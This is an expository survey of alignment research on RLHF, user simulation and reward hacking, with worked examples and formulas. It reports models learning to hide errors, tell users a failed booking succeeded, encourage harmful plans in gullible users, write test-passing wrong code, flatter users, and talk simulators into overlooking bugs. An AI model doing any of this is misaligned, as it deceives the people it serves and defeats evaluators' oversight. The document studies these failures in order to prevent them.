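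The results are good evidence that modelling states works better than copying words. The scores are still low, and nobody measured the states directly. The judge infers them from the written response, so if a user politely hides their anger, training treats "calm" as the correct answer. HumanLM's latent states are therefore what a reader would infer from the feedback, which may differ from the user's actual state.

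More accurate simulators wouldn't by themselves provide a safe target. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a person's goals remain undetermined even if the AI can predict everything the person will do. A coding assistant trained to get high ratings from a perfect simulator would still hide the bug to get its 0.9, as it would with a perfect reward model, and it could test far more explanations on the simulator than on any real user.

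A simulator could be more useful as a model of what users fail to notice. Lang and Forré's method needs such a model, along with a separate account of what the program actually does. If the simulator predicts that the user will believe the bug is gone, but tests show that it isn't, the developer can treat the 0.9 as praise for a repair and withhold it from the assistant, which didn't make one.

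## Whether AI learns to mislead or change the person

There are good theoretical reasons to expect ordinary RLHF to teach AI systems to mislead people, and several experiments have produced this result, though the best-known one has serious flaws. Fewer experiments have tested whether aiming AI at what people actually want prevents this, and they provide more evidence about misleading people than about changing what they want.

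### When people see only part of the result

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an evaluator who compares two courses of behaviour but sees only part of each, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer whichever course is worth more under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same observations, it learns how good each course of behaviour looks to the evaluator, and then trains the AI to look as good as possible.

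Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ how good it looks on average. If $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts 1 more. When the log mentions only the drivers, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped CUDA or hid a failure. Suppose the user thinks these are equally likely, and CUDA installs correctly half the time.

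| What the assistant does | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 |
| Try to install it and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install it and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure has a true value of −5, but the user estimates it at −2 because they give half the weight to the innocent explanation. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy looks better than the alternative and the evaluator overestimates its value by more. With these numbers, logging errors looks better only if the user thinks a silent log is more than 83% likely to conceal a failure.

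A very suspicious user causes a different problem. If CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten, the assistant should skip it. But a user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value skipping at −4.4 and an honest attempt at its true value of −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is *overjustification*, in which the AI accepts a worse result so that people underestimate it less. The paper compares it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

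Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these faults. This follows from the formula because a policy that is worth less but looks better must have a larger $E^+ - E^-$, which requires more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

The gap closes if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI behaves, because they can then work out the policy's average value without seeing anything, but nobody knows a chatbot that well. Giving the learning algorithm a correct model of the user's beliefs produced the best policy in three of four test cases. In the case in the table, the assistant still hid errors, because the feedback couldn't show whether the user valued a successful installation differently when error messages were off.

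### Hiding information for the user's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that shares the user's true utility sometimes has to hide information from the user. In their assistance game, the human and the AI each see only part of the world. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but give the human more information.

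The assistant may withhold information to pass on something only it knows. Suppose a user is choosing between two software libraries, and the assistant knows from its own tests that one crashes. It can't send messages, but it can decide which specification sheets the user sees. If the user and the assistant both understand that a missing sheet means "avoid this one", the assistant should withhold the sheet for the library that crashes. The user loses some details about that library but learns to avoid it, which matters more.

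An assistant can also hide information to learn what a person prefers. For example, almost every traveller would choose a cheap hotel in the centre over a very expensive one with a pool, so that choice reveals little. If the assistant hid the prices, the choice would show whether the traveller prefers a central location or a pool, which could help it plan later trips. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive to hide information can arise when people choose only by immediate results. It disappears if the person plays optimally, as in the paperclip game, where they choose partly to teach the AI. It also disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want.

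Finally, an assistant may hide information because people make mistakes. Suppose option A beats option B by one unit on half of all days and by seven units on the rest, and the user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula. A user who knows each day's lead picks the worse option 27% of the time on close days and almost never on the others, or about 13.5% overall. A user who knows only that A's average lead is four units picks it 1.8% of the time. Since A is always better, knowing the daily lead only leads the user to make more mistakes in this example.

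In all these cases the assistant gains only what the user gains, so hiding the information isn't gaming. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with less certainty. They also prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if single actions within it would count as interference.

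The assistant that hid a failed installation could produce the same silent log as one trying to help, but it made the user worse off, lowering the true value from 3.5 to 3. Developers therefore can't test for gaming just by checking whether an AI withholds information. For a chatbot, though, the innocent explanations for withholding are weak, because it can say "this library crashes" and ask about the pool. It might still withhold information to spare users a confusing choice, but that reason depends on the assistant being right about which mistakes they would make, and on users having some idea of what it leaves out.

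### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF misleads real people. Besides the programming problems, they used a reading task in which the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 people then had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model on a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots.

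| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. On the programming task, the trained models wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. Carelessness doesn't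 explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs.

The researchers also trained models on the true reward, which they gave only for correct answers and for programs that passed every official test. Correctness improved, and evaluators mistook wrong outputs for correct ones much less often than after ordinary RLHF. This supports using the underlying state as the target when developers can measure it, but it does not show whether an AI could infer that state from evaluators' mistaken ratings.

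Much of this evidence now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and re-ran part of the reading experiment. They found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training saw a version of the passage so short that in 86–88% of cases it lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they ran the original set-up themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

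They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or the lack of reasoning as well as on the missing text.

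The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. This defence is weak because those judges had other aids and the paper doesn't mention the restriction. Still, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

The reading results therefore provide little evidence about how often normal RLHF produces misleading AI, but they do show what a model may learn when it can't find the right answer and the reward can't check it. The programming results are more reliable, since passing tests depends on what a program does. But the set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which the ICLR blog post suggests may have rewarded dense code. Dense code was also one of the things that misled the evaluators.

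### Learning whom to mislead

An AI usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with that information. They had simulated users give a thumbs up or thumbs down to replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

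Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another, users wanted encouragement to drink, steal or hurt someone, and the model learned to give it. The same happened with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

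A third setting comes closer to changing the person. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience, which made them rate the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic. It shows that training can lead a model to steer what people do, but these conversations lasted only two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about slow changes in a person's values, like those of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

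The most troubling result came when Williams and colleagues varied how many users would reward bad advice. In the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice, even when the profiles didn't describe the gameable users as gullible. This policy earns the most reward because most users approve of honest advice, while the gameable few approve of harmful encouragement.

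Ordinary checks can miss such behaviour. When 2% of users could be gamed, the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. Adding conversations from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the filter became a second proxy. The assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, a subtler tactic that the filter missed.

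The experiment doesn't suggest that an assistant should know less about its users. Knowing that someone is easily persuaded would help an assistant that aimed at their welfare to be more careful with them, but aiming at ratings made the same knowledge useful for exploiting them. Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiment can't show how often real ratings have this effect.

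Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether such training also makes a model less honest elsewhere. They simulated 50 kinds of conversation with an AI therapist and had each simulated user rate the replies. Some users were "biased" towards unhealthy wishes, such as an alcoholic who wants to start drinking again. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the highest-rated conversations, or on both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated, and tested it on DeceptionBench, a set of questions unrelated to the therapy conversations. Before this training, the model gave deceptive answers 26.9% of the time.

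| Share of biased users in training | Deceptive answers, trained on the best-rated conversations | Deceptive answers, trained on the best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the rise when 10% of users are biased, but the rate falls again at 20%. The reported percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the increase is only a handful of answers. The results at 50% and 100% are better evidence that rewarding a model for pleasing biased users can make it more deceptive on other tasks. Scores on a separate honesty test also fell, even with 5% of users biased.

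Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

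Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The episode shows that the failure can reach real users and that their early approval may hide it. Several things changed at once, though, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the evidence from annotators, but they accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

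### Rating advice after its consequences

If people give misleading ratings because they don't yet know how things will turn out, developers could show them the consequences first. Waiting for real consequences can take months and may expose people to harm, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user talks to the AI and makes a decision, a language model predicts what happens next, and the evaluator rates the AI after seeing the prediction. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to a test of the proposed remedy, although the AI still learns from a rating.

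The argument compares two estimates of what a conversation is worth. Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends, $z$ the user's state of mind, and $U(s,z)$ the average value to the user of what follows. Then

$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U(s,z)]$$

The foresight estimate uses the user's belief $b$ about the world, which the AI can make too optimistic, while the hindsight estimate uses the probabilities $P^W$ from the model that simulates the outcome. The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight estimate, because it affects what they decide to do. But persuading a shopper that a television has a feature doesn't give the simulated television that feature.

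The paper's theorem concerns how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. It assumes that rewards lie between a minimum $\underline{r}$ and a maximum $\bar{r}$, that later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and that the evaluator compares outcomes by the Bradley–Terry–Luce rule. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps beyond the conversation, cutting off the future changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

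$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error can be as large as 9, almost the whole range of possible values, when the evaluator sees only the conversation. This maximum falls to about 3.1 after ten simulated steps and 0.05 after fifty. The theorem therefore supports long simulations, but it bounds only the error from stopping them early. It doesn't limit the error from an inaccurate simulation, and it assumes that the evaluator judges the outcomes correctly once they appear.

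Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. In the shopping task, a user needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the details of the three products. Buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $2,000 when $1,500 would have been enough scores 0.75. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and simulated the outcomes. Satisfaction here runs from −1 to 1.

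| Training of Llama-2-7B for the shopping task | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own small model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings of the conversation produced nearly perfect satisfaction but left users much worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three products had 8K resolution, when none did. The version trained with hindsight told the user that none did. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training with hindsight raised true utility.

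The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of a larger chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot right away, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
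|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Straight after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots (first row), so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. The differences in the other rows are large and statistically significant. This is good evidence that ratings can track true utility much better when people know the outcome.

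The task suits the method unusually well. The researchers told participants what to want, so nobody had to infer it, and a single fact settled whether a purchase was suitable. Participants chose between prepared questions, read answers generated in advance and didn't spend their own money. An AI that advises on a career or a marriage would need a simulation that covers years and correctly predicts much more than a television's resolution.

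### If the AI can influence the simulation

Hindsight protects the ratings only if what the AI says can't influence the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator then works from the facts about the products and the user's decision, so a false claim about a television can change what the user buys but not what they find when they unpack it. This also explains why the small simulator worked reasonably well. Its mistakes didn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot couldn't learn to cause them.

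This separation is easy for shopping because the product exists independently of the advice. A coding assistant writes the program whose consequences the simulator has to predict, so the simulator must read the assistant's work. If it also reads the comments and the explanation, they may convince it that the bug is gone. In the earlier example, fixing the bug earned a rating of 0.7, and hiding it earned $0.9 - 0.8p$ if the bug resurfaced with probability $p$ before the user gave a rating. Let $f$ be the share of bugs that the assistant talks the simulator into overlooking. Hiding the bug then earns

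$$0.9 - 0.8\,p\,(1-f)$$

If 60% of such bugs would resurface, an accurate simulator gives hiding the bug a rating of 0.42, and the assistant learns to fix it. Once the assistant can fool the simulator more than about 58% of the time, hiding the bug again earns a higher rating than fixing it. Running the program avoids this weakness, because an explanation can't change how the code runs. The assistant could still write code that detects the tests, as some models did in the MONA experiments.

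For other kinds of advice, leaving out the conversation would make the simulation useless. A therapist's words affect what happens to the patient, so a simulator needs them as input to predict the patient's next year. An AI therapist might then learn phrases that make the simulated patient recover but do nothing for a real one. The consistency condition on a value learner's actions would rule this out, but applying it would require knowing how the phrases affect real patients.

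A chatbot could also learn to prepare excuses, because the evaluator in this method considers both the outcome and the earlier conversation when rating it. If the chatbot warns every customer that electronics are unreliable, its rating may drop less when a television disappoints one of them. Developers could ask the evaluator to rate only the outcome, but the rating would then ignore whether the chatbot gave good advice and was unlucky.

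Even an accurate simulation and an honest evaluator don't help when the AI has changed what the person wants. Someone who learns that their television lacks 8K resolution can see that the chatbot misled them, but Bob, once converted, would still rate the AI highly even if he knew everything that had happened.

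## Whether a nearly correct target survives strong optimisation

An AI that aims at what a person wants still has to act on an estimate of those wants. Showing evaluators the consequences of advice, or modelling what they believe, can improve the estimate, but some error will remain. How much error is tolerable depends on how hard the AI optimises and which options it can find.

### A reward that is right about ordinary answers

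*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, labelled here as a good, a fair and a showy answer. The reward gives 60% of the weight to acceptability, the probability that an answer is acceptable, and 40% to a spurious feature that raters happened to like but that doesn't make an answer acceptable.

| Answer | Frequency before training | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
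|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Showy | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the good and fair answers correctly, and these make up 98% of what the model writes. Across all three answers, the reward's correlation with acceptability is 0.88, so a developer who tested it on typical answers would probably be satisfied. But the worst answer has the highest reward, which makes this an extremal case of Goodhart's law.

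The damage depends on $\tau$, the strength of the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The formula for the best policy under that penalty gives these averages:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Share of showy answers | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
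| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Once few fair answers are left, further optimisation replaces good answers with showy ones. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer can't tell from it when the answers start getting worse.

Gans recommends a stronger penalty when the reward may be wrong. Gans also suggests keeping the model general and selecting among its outputs afterwards, which makes the objective easier to change. Selection doesn't fix this fault if it uses the same reward. The highest-reward answer among 100 samples is a showy one 87% of the time.

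A slightly more faithful reward, with acceptability making up 62% of it instead of 60%, would make the good answer win. But if the AI then found an answer that was just as unacceptable as the showy one and had twice as much of the spurious feature, acceptability would have to make up more than 78% of the reward for the good answer to win again. A target that is accurate enough for one AI may therefore fail for another that searches more widely.

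### What the unhackability theorem proves

Ideally, a proxy would never reward a change that makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under the proxy. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

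$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which roughly means a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are slightly different. If the proxy is unhackable on such a set, and neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same value, then the two rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

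The theorem applies to the set of all policies that choose actions according to the current state. It still applies when the set is restricted to policies that score within any fixed margin of the best, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.

Suppose policies can also depend on the past. If two informative reward functions never conflict, they share a best policy and a worst policy. An agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow, and its chance of following the best one gives a scale from 0% to 100%. Now suppose some other policy is as good as the 60% mixture by the true reward and as good as the 80% mixture by the proxy. The 70% mixture is then better than that policy by the true reward but worse by the proxy. To avoid such conflicts, both functions must put every policy at the same point on the scale.

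When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues found that every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is informative but not equivalent to it, for example one that ranks some unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on a single line. Even so, a designer who doesn't know the true reward may be unable to identify such a proxy.

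A cleaning robot illustrates the difference between the two results. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is truly worth 1 point each, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed list of rooms, the proxy never ranks a worse list above a better one. But if the robot can act at random, it could always clean the attic and kitchen, and clean the bedroom half the time. That policy is truly worth 2.5 but scores 1.5 by the proxy. Always cleaning just the attic and bedroom is worth 2 and scores 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

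An agent that has stopped learning and acts on its best estimate of a person's utility is also maximising a proxy, so the theorem covers fidelity targets too. But it doesn't establish how large the losses are or whether training would lead to them. Some conflicts are also harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that its reward undervalues that outcome. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should limit the optimisation or the available policies.

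Knowing the true utility function exactly wouldn't be enough either, because an agent applies it to predicted outcomes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for the agent's model of the world. On large sets of policies, an agent using an imperfect model will almost inevitably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Restricting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee a safe model. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which any such reversal stays below a chosen size.

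### How performance falls as optimisation continues

The best-known measurements of this effect in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human because they could query it as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

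Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The gold score followed one of two curves, depending on whether they sampled $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, or used reinforcement learning:

$$\text{best of } n:\; d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models with more training data allowed higher gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance, so its effect resembled stopping early.

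These curves come from models far smaller than today's, and they compare one model's scores with another model's rather than with what people want. Skalse and colleagues cite less smooth curves from experiments in 2018 and 2022, in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. In the 2022 experiments, reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. If performance declines gradually, a developer can use occasional human checks to decide when to stop optimising, but such checks could easily miss the start of a sudden collapse.

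Staying close to the starting model may not always make training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that train first on fixed data and then on fresh answers of their own. In its experiments, a more cautious first stage made reward hacking worse, through answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. Developers often assume that such caution makes the second stage safer.

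### Accurate on average or accurate everywhere

Alignment researchers disagree about whether small errors in a target are fatal. Some argue that an approximation is good enough if it is roughly right everywhere the AI can reach. Simple arithmetic supports them. If an estimate $\hat U$ is never more than $\epsilon$ away from the true utility $U$, then

$$U(\text{chosen}) \;\ge\; \hat U(\text{chosen}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \hat U(\text{best}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; U(\text{best}) - 2\epsilon$$

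If a proxy's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most 0.05, the policy the AI chooses is at most 0.1 worse than the best one available, however hard it searches. This is compatible with the unhackability theorem, which guarantees that an imperfect proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not that the resulting loss is large.

Others reply that feedback never provides an estimate like this. Training makes a reward model accurate on average over its data, where the showy answer counts for 2%. The AI then looks for the highest estimate, which may be the highest because it is wrong. They also think it is misleading to describe a proxy as true utility plus a little noise. A learned proxy may match true utility on familiar cases for reasons that don't apply to other cases, where the two may be almost unrelated.

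The disagreement is partly about what rare errors look like. When errors and true values follow equal bell curves, as in the earlier example of regressional error, a higher score still means a higher expected value. Suppose instead that true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores match them exactly except for a fault that adds 10 points to one candidate in a thousand. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates gives an average true value of about 2.3. With 10,000 candidates, the average falls to about 1.5, because the winner almost always has the fault. Without the fault, it would be about 3.9.

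The same thing can happen to the coding assistant. The original example had only one misleading explanation, and a rough correction to the hidden bug's estimated value was enough. But if one explanation in a thousand still gets past the correction, an assistant that tries ten explanations has about a 1% chance of finding one that does, and an assistant that tries a thousand has about a 63% chance.

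The pessimists have the better argument about capable AI that searches widely, because nothing in ordinary training limits how wrong its estimate of what people want can be for unfamiliar options. Their argument is weaker for a chatbot that stays close to answers people have already judged. Developers can therefore make an imperfect target safer by restricting the AI to options where the estimate is accurate, or by improving the estimate for the other options the AI is likely to consider.

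### Staying near a reference policy

In work separate from the Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and other researchers defined a good proxy as one whose correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as the model before RLHF. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They defined reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* sets out these definitions and builds on them.

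Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

$$J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and $\mu$ is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy's $\mu$ differs from the reference policy's. It penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. A policy that always gives the showy answer has a KL divergence of 3.9 and a $\chi^2$ of 49, compared with 0.7 and 1.04 for one that always gives the good answer.

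*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further and maximises the worst result that the correlation allows. The true reward consists of a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder that it doesn't. The method assumes that the remainder counts against the new policy as much as possible. If $\hat R$ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in true reward is at least

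$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

in units of the true reward's standard deviation. Both methods choose well in Gans's example, given the true correlation of 0.88:

| Policy | Average reward | Reward after ORPO's penalty | Guaranteed change in acceptability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting mixture | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0 | 0 |
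| Always the good answer | 0.620 | 0.586 | +0.109 | +0.157 |
| Always the showy answer | 0.640 | 0.404 | −0.343 | −0.343 |

The researchers tested the robust method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and tomato watering, and on an RLHF task. The robust method's worst-case reward, which it is trained to maximise, was better than ORPO's, but its true reward was only competitive. A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. This version did best when the features were right, but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

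Both methods need a value for $\rho$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The guarantee also fails if the policy does things that the reference policy never does. ORPO's agents sometimes did, because the network that estimates how far a policy has strayed was undertrained. Training it for longer made this much rarer.

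These methods limit the optimisation but don't make the target more faithful. In Gans's example, they would avoid the showy answer just as much if it were the best of the three, because they penalise rare answers. They also depend on a reference policy that already behaves well.

### Repairing the target where the AI exploits it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the target itself. Unlike inverse reward design, their method asks people about the behaviour that a written reward produces, in a repeated cycle:

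1. Train an agent on the current reward function.
2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Learn a correction from these comparisons, and add it to the original reward.

The learning rule changes the reward only where it conflicts with people's preferences. There, it tends to lower the score of the behaviour they rejected instead of raising the score of the one they chose, because most reward hacking exploits rewards that are too high. In Gans's example, one reliable comparison could be enough. It would show that people prefer the good answer to the showy one, and lowering the showy answer's reward by slightly more than 0.02 would give the good answer the higher reward.

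Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with faulty rewards. In the traffic task, the original reward was the average speed of all cars, so self-driving cars learned to block a motorway's on-ramp, which kept slow, merging vehicles off the road. In the pandemic task, the reward ignored the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept strict rules in place when infections were low.

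After two rounds of corrections, the repaired rewards produced much better behaviour than any competing method on three tasks and matched the best one on the fourth, traffic. By the end, the method matched or beat every competitor on all four. The competitors included learning a reward from scratch and staying close to the reference policy. Agents trained on the repaired rewards also outperformed their reference policies, and the method kept its lead even when the reference policy was random.

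Repair makes the target more faithful, at least on behaviour that the agent has already tried. It doesn't guarantee that the target will withstand further optimisation. When agents trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

The researchers simulated all the comparisons from the true reward, with some random error. With real users, repair depends on evaluators who can recognise faults, because corrections learned from mistaken comparisons could make the reward worse.

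Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, change the form of the target because, they argue, a single score lets a model improve on one quality, such as length, while others decline. Their preference model compares answers along three learned dimensions and puts these on the same scale before combining them. If the differences between answers start to concentrate on one dimension, the training gives that dimension less weight and limits optimisation by tightening the KL penalty.

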